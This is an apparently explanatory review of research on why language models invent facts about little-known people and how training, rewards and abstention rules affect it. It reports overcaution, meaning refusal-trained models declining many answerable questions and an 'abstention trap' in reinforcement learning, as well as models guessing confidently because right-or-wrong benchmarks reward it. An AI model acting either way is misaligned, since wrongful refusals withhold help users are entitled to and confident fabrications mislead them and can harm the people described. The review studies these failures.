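Studying half-known names requires a finer scale than famous, obscure and invented. In a follow-up study of twelve models, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) sorted 1,200 Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities into ten bands by Wikipedia page views and added 240 invented names.

In the seven models trained heavily on Polish text, the familiarity score rose with page views, with average rank correlations from 0.28 to 0.57. In the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, the average correlation was at most 0.11, although these models still separated real names from invented ones.

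Differences in training text seem to explain much of this. Brzezinka compared two of the Polish models with the models their developers had started from. Further training on Polish text had raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. A name can therefore be partly familiar, and more familiar to one model than to another of similar size.

An assistant's response to a given level of familiarity is a separate matter. Gemma-4-12B was the only one of these models that declined questions without steering. Steering it along a single familiarity pattern raised the share of questions it declined about well-known names from 24% to 100%, and steering it in the other direction lowered the share for unknown names from 73% to zero. Steering can therefore make the same model either refuse to discuss a celebrity or describe someone who does not exist, but Che and Li's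 results show that such an effect does not prove the model relies on this pattern in ordinary use.

### Errors that look like knowledge

The signals described so far work best for names that rarely appear in a model's training data. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that these signals reflect whether a model is drawing on stored information about a person, not whether its answer is true.

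A wrong answer can also draw on stored information. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model might wrongly give Chicago as his birthplace. Cheang and colleagues call this an associated error. The error is unassociated if a model completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" but has learned nothing that connects her to Portland.

To label errors, researchers asked pretrained versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 questions each about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. They then ran each question through the model again while blocking attention to the person's name. If the answer depended heavily on the name, this should change the next-token probabilities a lot.

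The study measured the change with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The threshold was the average change for correct answers. If that average is 0.30, a wrong answer whose probabilities change by 0.40 counts as associated, and one whose probabilities change by 0.10 counts as unassociated.

This threshold is quite strict because many correct answers must themselves fall below the average for correct answers. An error can therefore depend on the name as much as an ordinary correct answer does and still count as unassociated. The method also divides a continuous scale into two groups, and answers about half-known people could easily fall near the boundary.

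Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by Wikipedia page views, and the least and most viewed groups differed greatly:

| Llama 3 8B's answers | Least viewed people | Most viewed people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated error | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated error | 94% | 34% |

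Associated errors are concentrated among better-known people. They make up about 29% of errors about the most viewed people but only 1% of errors about the least viewed.

The researchers then tested how well five signals could separate each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROC values for Llama:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
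| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Internal state just before the answer | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

All five signals detect unassociated errors fairly well, but none works well for associated errors. Token probability does no better than chance on associated errors, so Llama assigns these false answers about the same probability as its correct ones. Mistral shows the same pattern. Checking whether five sampled answers agree also works better for unassociated errors (0.84) than for associated ones (0.62).

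Some of the contrast follows from how the errors were labelled. Cheang and colleagues define associated errors by their dependence on attention to the name, so attention is bound to look similar for these errors and for correct answers. They acknowledge this, and point out that the internal states at the name and before the answer show the same overlap when examined separately.

The internal signals may score highly on unassociated errors partly because they distinguish obscure people from famous ones. Page views alone reach 0.87, because most of these errors are about little-known people and most correct answers are about better-known ones. A detector could score well this way and still be poor at identifying which of several statements about the same person are false.

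### What this means for a half-known academic

The evidence is clearest for Paul Dremmick. His name should look unfamiliar to the model, and a false answer about him would almost certainly not be associated with his name. A developer could in principle detect the problem before the model answers, but Bielik shows that a model with a signal that the name is unfamiliar may still describe him as if he were famous.

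The kind of error a model makes about Osslund depends largely on the question. Her dozen documents may be enough for the model to connect her name with history and her university, but only one page gives her birthday. If the model makes up a date, the error will probably be unassociated and fairly easy to detect. If a user asks for one of her books, the model may use what it has learned about her field to produce a plausible title, as Haiku did for Karpathy. That error could look much more like real recall.

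This could plausibly make confident fabrications most common about half-known people, but the experiments don't establish that it does. Haiku declined to name a paper by Batson, whereas some of the models that Monperrus tested invented parts of his career. In Cheang and colleagues' data, associated errors were more common in the most viewed group than in the least viewed. Yet Llama 3 8B got 48% of its answers wrong even in the most viewed group, so many of those people were only half-known to the model. A larger model would have learned more about them, and its associated errors might be more common for people with less coverage, including academics like Osslund.

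## Can training teach a model to admit that it does not know a person?

Training can teach a model to decline most questions about people it has learned nothing about. It is much less effective at preventing false answers that draw on something the model has learned, and it makes the model decline some questions it would have answered correctly. Training examples that contain new facts can also damage the model's recall of facts it learned earlier.

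### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't hold

Post-training usually begins with fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on a fairly small set of questions with example answers. People or other models write those answers, which may contain facts the model never learned. For example, an answer might correctly give Henrike Osslund's birthday when the model has retained nothing about her. Researchers have long suspected that such examples teach models to make unsupported claims.

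Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this suspicion on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. To find out which facts it already held, they put each question to it with ten different sets of sample questions in the prompt. For each set they collected the model's top answer and 16 more answers sampled with some randomness, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

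| Category | Top answers | Randomly sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Not needed | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Not needed | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

The question "What kind of work does Scott McGrew do?" was weakly known. The model's top answers included "film director" and "actor", but the correct answer, "journalist", appeared in the random samples.

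Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts, then tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. It performed best after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned few of the unknown facts, and leaving them out made almost no difference. With longer training, the unknown facts lowered accuracy. When the set contained only unknown facts, overall accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best point to 25.8% after 50 passes, and accuracy on the facts the model had known best before fine-tuning fell from 96% to 56%.

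A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model now answers correctly, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the set consists of unknown facts, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about four points. Measured accuracy for such a set fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

The model also made more errors on kinds of question that were absent from the training set. Training it on facts it didn't know about where places are, for example, could increase errors about who founded an organisation. Gekhman and colleagues thought the model was learning a general habit of answering without knowledge. They tested only one model, but Llama 3's developers applied the lesson by matching their fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

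### Learned guessing or forgetting?

Newer models show the same damage, but its cause may be different. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on equal numbers of highly known and unknown facts, then tested them on other facts they had known well. The smallest model's accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

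To find the cause, they taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. If the model were only learning to answer without knowledge, both kinds should have reduced its accuracy by similar amounts. Training on a million realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, compared with at most 4 points for a million codes. With 10,000 places of each kind, the loss grew steadily as the names became more like real ones, from 2 points for pure codes to 10 for realistic names.

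Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference. The model represents similar names in similar ways, so training it to place Bergadena in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. The same may well happen with people. Teaching a model about thousands of obscure historians with ordinary names could then damage what it had learned about others with similar names.

But this experiment's main test covered only facts the model had known well, so interference explains how a model loses a fact but not why it invents a birthday for Paul Dremmick. A learned habit of guessing could still be the reason.

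Interference is fairly easy to reduce. One method is self-distillation, in which developers save a copy of the model early in fine-tuning and penalise later versions for moving away from the copy's output probabilities. This cut the loss of accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Another method is to update only the attention layers. A model trained this way learned the question format but just 1% of the new facts, and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. Both methods also worked on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, where they reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7 and 0.9 respectively. Neither method teaches a model to decline questions it cannot answer.

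### How labels shape answers about unfamiliar people

The answers paired with unfamiliar training questions strongly influence what a model later says about unfamiliar people. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) observe that a model can't easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar question, but can still reduce its training error by learning what kind of answer such questions usually have. They predicted that the model would give that kind of answer whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

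They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was.

A second experiment used quiz questions and three sets of labels. When every training question was labeled with its true answer, the model gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar training questions were labeled "I don't know", the model instead declined more often as test questions became less familiar. The third set had the same number of "I don't know" labels, but assigned regardless of familiarity, and the model declined about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Adding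 refusals to the training data therefore works only if they are attached to questions the model can't answer.

This plausibly explains how fine-tuning could produce a false biography of Dremmick. If the training examples include detailed biographies of people the model barely knows, it can learn to respond to unfamiliar names with detailed biographies. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers wholly unfamiliar questions and doesn't settle what happens with partly familiar ones, so it offers less guidance about Osslund.

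### A recipe for refusal training

The label "I don't know" became the basis of a method called refusal tuning. An early version, *R-Tuning* (2023), used models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes its two stages as finding the questions a model gets wrong and then training it on new labels. With Gekhman and colleagues' stricter test of knowledge added, the procedure is:

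1. Collect questions with reliable answers about people of very different prominence.
2. Ask the model each question many times, with varied prompts.
3. Mark a question as unknown if the model never answers it correctly.
4. Keep the true answer as the label for known questions, and use "I don't know" for unknown ones.
5. Fine-tune the model briefly on the mixture. *R-Tuning* used a single pass.
6. Test it on people who were not in the training set, counting right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately for well-known and little-known people.

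The labels are specific to one model, because a large model may be able to answer a question that a small one cannot. Developers therefore need to repeat steps 2 and 3 for each model they train.

Step 3 can also count a lucky guess as knowledge. If a model spread its guesses evenly over 365 birthdays, it would guess the right one at least once in 170 tries about 37% of the time. The procedure would then treat the birthday as known and train the model to state it. Requiring several right answers would avoid most such mistakes for birthdays.

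But a cut-off that is too strict labels partly known facts as unknown, and those facts benefit most from training on true answers. In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, a model fine-tuned only on highly known facts got 60% of the "maybe known" questions right. One fine-tuned on "maybe known" facts got 70%, with almost no loss on highly known ones. For someone like Osslund, training can either bring out a partly known fact or teach the model to withhold it, depending on where developers set the cut-off.

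Gekhman and colleagues also tried the "I don't know" label on a training set that was half unknown. They report accuracy only on the questions the model answered, but that figure and the share answered give the outcomes for all questions:

| Label for unknown facts | Length of training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Best point | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Best point | 36% | 22% | 41% |
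| True answer | 50 passes | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34% | 21% | 44% |

At the best point, the new labels removed about five wrong answers for every right answer lost. They also kept long training from lowering the accuracy of the answers the model gave, which stayed at 62%.

### Errors that refusal training misses

The benefit of training a model to refuse depends heavily on the kind of error. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 questions that it had answered correctly and 1,000 that had produced unassociated errors, which depend little on the person's name. They kept the correct answers as labels and replaced each error with one of ten refusals. The fine-tuned model declined to answer 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors, which draw on things the model has learned about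 the person.

It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. That is slightly more often than it declined the questions that had produced associated errors, so its refusals did not distinguish those errors from correct answers.

Training directly on associated errors hardly helped. A second model, fine-tuned on 1,000 associated errors, declined to answer 33% of the questions that produced such errors and 23.5% of the questions that produced unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues argue that unassociated errors look alike inside the model, so it can learn one pattern and apply it to new names, while associated errors differ from person to person and resemble correct recall.

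The effect on a whole set of answers can be estimated by applying the first model's refusal rates to all 12,293 of Llama's original answers:

| Type of answer | Before training | Left after refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | about 2,470 |
| Associated error | 1,406 | about 1,010 |
| Unassociated error | 7,381 | about 1,330 |

The share of given answers that are correct would rise from 29% to 51%, but associated errors would grow from 16% to 43% of all errors. Refusal training would remove most of the errors that are easy to detect, and the fewer errors that remained would be harder to recognise as false. This is mostly good news for Dremmick. For Osslund, the training could remove an invented birthday but leave an invented book in her field.

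### Refusing known people, and transfer to new ones

The model wrongly declined almost three in ten answerable questions, which is a serious drawback, though this is partly because half the labels in its training set were refusals. Finished assistants can also refuse too much, as Gemma-4-12B did with some famous athletes, but developers can adjust how often this happens.

It is less clear how well refusal carries over to new kinds of people. *R-Tuning* reports that models trained to decline on some tasks also did so on others. This is plausible because Ferrando and colleagues found the same signs of an unfamiliar name across athletes, films, cities and songs, so a model trained on one kind of entity could use those signs for another.

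A model can also learn the wrong cue for declining. In Kazei's tests, Qwen3-1.7B declined questions about recent years but none about obscure facts. If most of the unknown people in a training set were minor athletes, a model might learn to decline questions about sport. None of these experiments trains a model on one profession and tests it on another, which would be the most direct way to check whether a model taught to decline questions about unknown athletes also declines them about unknown surgeons or historians.

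### Rewards that make declining worthwhile

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to refuse without anyone writing a label for each question. The model generates answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Whether the model learns to guess therefore depends on how guesses are scored compared with refusals.

Kang and colleagues trained two models under different scoring rules. Both rules gave 2 points for a right answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. The first rule also deducted 3 points for "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right was better. Under the second, "I don't know" scored 0. A guess with probability p of being right scores 2p − 3(1 − p) on average, so guessing was better only when p was above 60%. On unfamiliar questions, the first model increasingly guessed and the second increasingly declined to answer.

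Biographies are harder to score than short answers because one biography can contain dozens of claims. Checking every claim against documents during training would be too slow, so Kang and colleagues trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score. They trained the first reward model on biographies written by GPT-3.5. These contained many true facts that the smaller reward model could not verify, and it learned to score unfamiliar claims too generously. They then trained another on biographies that Llama 2 itself had written, in which unfamiliar claims were more often false, and it learned to give such claims low scores.

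The share of true facts in the finished biographies was 47% after ordinary fine-tuning, 53% with the generous reward model and 64% with the stricter one. Training with the stricter reward model led to about as many true facts as training with the generous one, and far fewer false ones. This suggests that training can teach a model to leave out doubtful details without refusing to discuss a person.

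Later methods use a simpler scale, on which a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer receives a fixed penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two such methods, TruthRL, which uses a penalty of 1, and Reinforced Hesitation, which trains a separate model for each penalty. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead varies the reward for declining to answer. A moderate reward greatly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

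Fixed rewards can also push a model into declining too often, which *KARL* (2026) calls an "abstention trap". It comes from a common training method that generates several responses to the same question, then scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model gives six wrong answers, each with a reward of −1, and declines twice, each with a reward of 0. The average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each wrong answer scores about −0.6 and each time the model declines scores (0 + 0.75)/0.43, or about +1.7.

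Reducing the penalty from 1 to 0.1 changes neither score, because the average and the spread shrink by the same factor. Training therefore favours refusal equally at any penalty size, as long as a group contains no right answer. *KARL* found that such groups dominate early training, so a model can settle into refusing before it has generated enough answers to show which questions it can get right. Refusing does no harm for Dremmick's birthday, but it could suppress a fact about Osslund that the model would produce in one attempt out of twenty.

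*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward for each question to avoid this. It trains search agents, models that look for documents before answering. The basic reward for declining is 1 minus an estimate of the agent's chance of success, so declining earns about 0.8 when that chance is 20% and 0.1 when it is 90%. A further deduction applies when training starts to collapse into one behaviour.

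Another option is to reward accurate statements of confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues have a model give a confidence c with each answer, and subtract the square of its error from the reward. The error is 1 − c if the answer is right and c if it is wrong. When the true chance of being right is p, the average deduction is:

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

This average penalty is smallest when c equals p, so the model does best by reporting its real chance of being right. For an answer that is right 40% of the time, the average penalty is 0.40 if the model states a confidence of 80%, and 0.24 if it states 40%. Such a model wouldn't need to refuse, because it could give a date for Osslund's birthday with a confidence of 1%, although a reader might still copy the date and leave out the number.

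### Why right-or-wrong tests reward guessing

Developers could use any of these rewards, but most tests of language models give them a reason not to. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after post-training largely because the tests developers compete on give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is the better choice however small p is, even for a birthday, where the chance of being right is 1 in 365.

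Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. The first declines to answer the other 40, while the second guesses and gets four right. If only correct answers earn points, the second model scores 64 and the first 60, although the second has made 36 false statements. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but a refusal might still score lower on its marking scale than a fairly good answer that contains fabrications.

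They propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question, which makes the marking scheme an open rubric. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and declining earns 0, the average score for answering is:

average score = p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero when p(1 + L) is greater than L, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds the threshold

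t = L/(1 + L)

With a penalty of L = 3, the threshold is 3/4, or 75%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average, so it is worth giving. An answer with a 60% chance earns 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so declining is better. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3. In the example of two models, a penalty of 3 would leave the cautious model's score at 60 and lower the guesser's to −44.

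Some exams use similar penalties for wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues stress that candidates know the rules in advance. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores better when it is high and a bolder model scores better when it is low, but a model that knows the penalty can adapt to it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* applies the same idea to training and reports good control over the confidence target with little loss of general ability.

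*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the 2026 Nature version of the argument, includes a case study of four frontier models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. All four scored below zero when wrong answers carried penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that declined every question would have scored higher, at zero. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers a model gave were right. The results partly reflect the test's difficulty, because OpenAI selected questions that earlier GPT-4 models had got wrong.

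Newer models can do better on other questions. On the latest AA-Omniscience set, Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% right and about 12% wrong, which would give it 43 points out of 100 at a penalty of 3 per wrong answer. At a penalty of 9 it would score −29, so even this model answers too readily for a setting in which an error does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good.

### Is grading the main cause?

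Grading is very likely one cause of continued guessing, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the main one. Kang and colleagues' experiment shows that changing only the reward for declining can turn a guessing model into a cautious one. *KARL* finds that right-or-wrong rewards improve accuracy but eliminate refusals. These results show what such rewards can do when developers train on them directly, but not how much of the fabrication in a commercial assistant they cause.

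Huang and colleagues followed the Tülu 3 model through post-training and found that most of the increase in wrong answers given with near certainty came before the stage where answers are automatically marked right or wrong. They attribute the increase to preference training, combined with people's preference for assertive replies. If they are right, changing the benchmarks would leave much of the problem in place.

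This evidence doesn't rule out an indirect effect, which Kalai and colleagues' argument allows for. Developers choose training examples and methods partly by how much they raise benchmark scores, so right-or-wrong tests could influence every stage of post-training. To test this, developers would have to repeat the whole process of choosing data and methods under different marking schemes, and the researchers in these studies didn't do this.

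Current models also differ in how often they guess, even though their developers compete on many of the same public benchmarks. On AA-Omniscience, two versions of Gemini 4 rarely guess when they lack an answer, whereas Claude Fable 5.2 often does. Developers can evidently train models to decline without waiting for those benchmarks to change, though some models may answer fewer questions correctly as a result.

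A penalty also helps only if the model can tell which answers are doubtful. Dremmick's birthday is an easy case. A guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so any penalty above 1/364 of a point makes declining the better choice. But a model that is 80% confident about facts about people like Osslund, and right only 40% of the time, would still answer at a stated penalty of 3 and lose an average of 1.4 points per question. Training with the penalty could correct this, because the marker would penalize its actual errors. However, Cheang and colleagues' results suggest that where false and correct answers look alike inside the model, it would learn to decline both or neither.

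Finally, a single penalty is the same for every error, however harmful. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the question, the use and the user. A test with a penalty of 3 would deduct three points for inventing a birthday for Osslund, which might waste a reader's time, and the same three points for inventing a criminal conviction, which could lose her a job.

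## Can a system decline to answer when a person is too rarely documented?

A developer can build a system that declines to answer about rarely documented people, but counting how often a person's name appears is a crude way to decide when, because the count is the same whatever the user asks. A better rule estimates whether the particular answer is right, and it works best when it combines the model's token probabilities with a count of how often the person and the proposed answer appear together. Most of the evidence concerns subjects with Wikipedia articles, so it is a weaker guide to people like Henrike Osslund and Paul Dremmick.

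Such a rule is separate from the model, so the developer can change it without retraining and can set a stricter cut-off for a medical directory than for a quiz game.

### Counting the name

The most direct check is to look up the name in the training corpus. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo 2, a family of models whose four trillion tokens of training text are public. (This Min is not the author of FActScore.) It uses Infini-gram, a search tool that keeps a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. All occurrences of "Henrike Osslund" are next to each other in that list, so the tool can count them within milliseconds by finding the first and last. The index takes up about 28 terabytes of disk space and requires about 100 hours to build on 128 processors, but it needs no graphics chips.

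The QuCo-RAG system fetches documents before the model answers if the names in a question appear fewer than 1,000 times on average. Min and colleagues mention declining to answer only as a possible future use, but their results show roughly what a refusal rule would achieve. They sorted 1,000 questions by average count and recorded how often a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was right without any documents. It got 12.5% right where the average was 50 or less, and 25% where it was higher. Declining the first group would have prevented 364 wrong answers and lost 52 right ones, but three-quarters of the remaining 584 answers would still have been wrong. The model had trouble even with well-documented subjects because the questions required it to combine several facts, for example to identify the mother of a film's director.

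Counts of ordinary phrases also do poorly by themselves. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, counted short token sequences in the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train the RedPajama models. On general-knowledge questions, the frequency of the question's wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6, and token probability did better. Adding counts to token probability raised one simple classifier's accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% on TriviaQA. The gain was larger on another question set, but one of the classifiers there worked partly by detecting cases where the model had printed "Q:" instead of an answer. Because the study counted all kinds of phrases, its results may understate how much a count of names alone would help.

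Public proxies for training frequency, such as Wikipedia page views, are easy to look up. However, page views barely correlate with training frequency among the least-mentioned people, and most living people have no Wikipedia article. A rule based on page views would therefore treat Osslund and Dremmick alike and decline every question about either.

### Counting the person and the answer together

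QuCo-RAG also checks each sentence after the model writes it. A small model picks out the pairs of names or dates that the sentence links, and Infini-gram searches the corpus for a stretch of 1,000 tokens that contains both. In one test, OLMo 2 had to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. It correctly named the director, Xawery Żuławski, but gave his mother as "Anna Żuławski". The two names never appear together in the corpus, so the system ran a search and found the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

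In a sample of wrong answers, this check flagged 52% of the false sentences on one question set and 47% on another. In most of the cases it missed, the two names appeared together in the corpus, but the model had stated the wrong relation between them. A stricter version, which also requires the corpus to contain the exact phrase linking the names, flagged 77% to 81% of the false sentences.

The stricter version is less suitable for deciding when to decline, because a corpus often states a fact in different words. Zhang and colleagues found that 44% of the five-token sequences in one set of ordinary questions were missing from their corpus. After a false alarm, QuCo-RAG only runs an unnecessary search, but a system that declined after every alarm would withhold many true statements.

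Ni and colleagues used counts to correct a model's confidence. They combined the token probability of each answer with three numbers: the popularity of the subject, the popularity of the model's answer, and the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both. They trained a small neural network on half of the questions to predict from these four inputs whether an answer was right, and tested it on the other half. The table shows how often each method correctly judged an answer right or wrong, averaged over their three models and three question sets.

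| Basis for the judgment | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|
| The model says whether it is certain | 54% |
| Popularity of the subject | 69% |
| Popularity of the model's answer | 69% |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 76% |
| Token probability | 78% |
| Co-occurrence of subject and answer | 80% |
| Token probability and all three counts | 84% |

The full combination beat token probability by 5.24 percentage points on average, but the gain varied widely and may be smaller for stronger models. On films, it was 12.7 points for Qwen2 and 0.4 for GPT-3.5, which got nearly all of them right anyway. On basketball players, the only set whose subjects are people, the gains were 6.4 points for Llama 3, 1.8 for Qwen2 and 0.7 for GPT-3.5.

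Co-occurrence helps most because the models' wrong answers tended to be more popular than the right ones but to appear with the subject in fewer articles. Llama 3, for example, named Coline Serreau as the director of *Itinéraire d'un enfant gâté* with 95% confidence, when the director is Claude Lelouch. Only one article mentioned both Serreau and the film, compared with an average of 15 for the film questions. The film and Serreau were also less popular than average, and the corrected estimate rejected the answer.

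The correction can also reject a right answer. Llama 3 correctly named Rob Epstein as the director of *The Celluloid Closet* with 99% confidence, but the count of articles mentioning both him and the film was zero. Ni and colleagues report that adding the counts fixed 6.0% of judgments and made 1.2% wrong that had been right.

### Using the model's own familiarity with a name

A developer without a corpus can ask the model for estimates instead. Ni and colleagues had each model rate, from 1 to 10, how familiar it was with the subject, with its own answer and with the relationship between them. Using these ratings in place of real counts gave correct judgments 80.3% of the time, compared with 78.4% for token probability alone. This is about a third of the gain from real counts, and it requires three short extra questions. Giving the models sample ratings to imitate didn't help.

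Another option is to measure the internal signs of familiarity that appear when a model reads a name. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, fed models the text "This document describes" followed by a name, and recorded the internal state at the end of the name. From this they predicted the share of questions about that entity the model would answer correctly:

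predicted accuracy = σ(θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + θ₃z₃ + …)

- Each z is one number from the internal state, averaged over three layers about three-quarters of the way through the model.
- Each θ is a weight learned from other entities, for which the researchers had already tested the model with about five questions each.
- σ is the sigmoid, which keeps the prediction between 0 and 1.

The internal measure's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 in six models, all now old. Raw Wikipedia page views correlated at 0.32 at most. That comparison understates how well page views can predict accuracy, because a few celebrities with very high counts can dominate the correlation. In a test on biographies written by the model Vicuna 13B, the logarithm of page views reached 0.65, compared with 0.66 for the internal measure.

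The prediction takes little compute because the model only has to process the name. But it requires a set of questions with known answers and access to the model's internal state, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

A probe of this kind doesn't need separate training for every profession. Brzezinka trained probes on one group to distinguish famous names from invented ones, then tested them on another. The probes transferred almost perfectly between Polish athletes, writers and musicians, with AUROCs of at least 0.985. Transfer between cities and people was less reliable, with an AUROC of 0.64 in one case, partly because the questions about cities began differently. A developer would therefore need to test a probe on the varied wording of real users' questions.

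A familiarity score, like a count of how often a name appears, describes the person rather than the particular fact. Osslund's score would be nearly the same for a question about her university, which most documents about her mention, as for one about her birthday, which only one page gives.

### Checking whether repeated answers agree

If a model is guessing, it may give a different answer each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turn this into a score. They ask a model the same question ten times, with some randomness, and group the answers by meaning, so that "3 March" and "March 3" count as the same date. In its simplest form, the score is:

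semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + …)

Each p is the share of answers in one group. If five attempts at Osslund's birthday all give the same date, the entropy is 0. If two give 3 March and the other three each give a different date, the entropy is 1.33. If all five differ, it is 1.61. The system declines when the entropy is above a chosen cut-off.

Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy calculated without grouping the answers by meaning reached 0.69, as did a classifier trained on the models' internal states. The classifier got worse when the test questions differed from its training questions.

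Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little other biographical coverage online. They labelled 150 claims as true or false by hand. A model then wrote questions that each claim would answer, because regenerating the whole biography would not work when one version might describe a person's family and the next their career. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the entropy over the questions for each claim.

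The method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Rejecting the most doubtful claims also made the rest more accurate, but once 20% were rejected, slightly better results came from a rival method, which shows the model its other sampled answers before asking whether the claim is true. The people in this test resemble Osslund more than most quiz subjects do, but there were only 21 of them and the model is several generations old.

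The main drawback is the number of extra answers the system must generate. For a biography with seven claims, two questions per claim and three answers per question, it needs 42 answers, plus more model calls to write the questions and compare the answers.

A more basic weakness of checking for agreement is that a model can repeat the same mistake. If it always gives a better-known historian's birthday as Osslund's, the entropy of its answers is zero. The assistants that Huang and colleagues tested usually repeated their near-certain errors, so the check would miss many of them.

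Brzezinka compared semantic entropy with the concentration of a model's internal activity. Concentration was better at separating famous athletes from invented ones (0.95 to 0.98, against 0.71 to 0.83 for entropy). Brzezinka concludes that entropy is better at predicting whether an answer is correct, with scores of 0.78 to 0.87. But the correctness test for entropy included obscure and invented athletes, while the one for concentration covered only famous athletes. Some of entropy's success may therefore come from separating familiar names from unfamiliar ones, which concentration also does well.

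### What a cut-off does to 100 questions

Every cut-off trades errors against coverage. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about people, with these invented results:

| Documents that name the person | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| 10 to 1,000 | 35 | 17 | 18 |
| Fewer than 10 | 25 | 2 | 23 |

The developer could make the system decline every question about people documented fewer than a certain number of times. Alternatively, the system could use token probability and co-occurrence to estimate the chance that each answer is right, and decline if it is below 50%. Suppose the second rule keeps 25 right and 4 wrong answers from the top group, 14 right and 4 wrong from the middle group, and none from the bottom group.

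| Rule | Coverage | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 47 | 53 |
| Decline below 10 documents | 75% | 45 | 30 |
| Decline at 1,000 documents or fewer | 40% | 28 | 12 |
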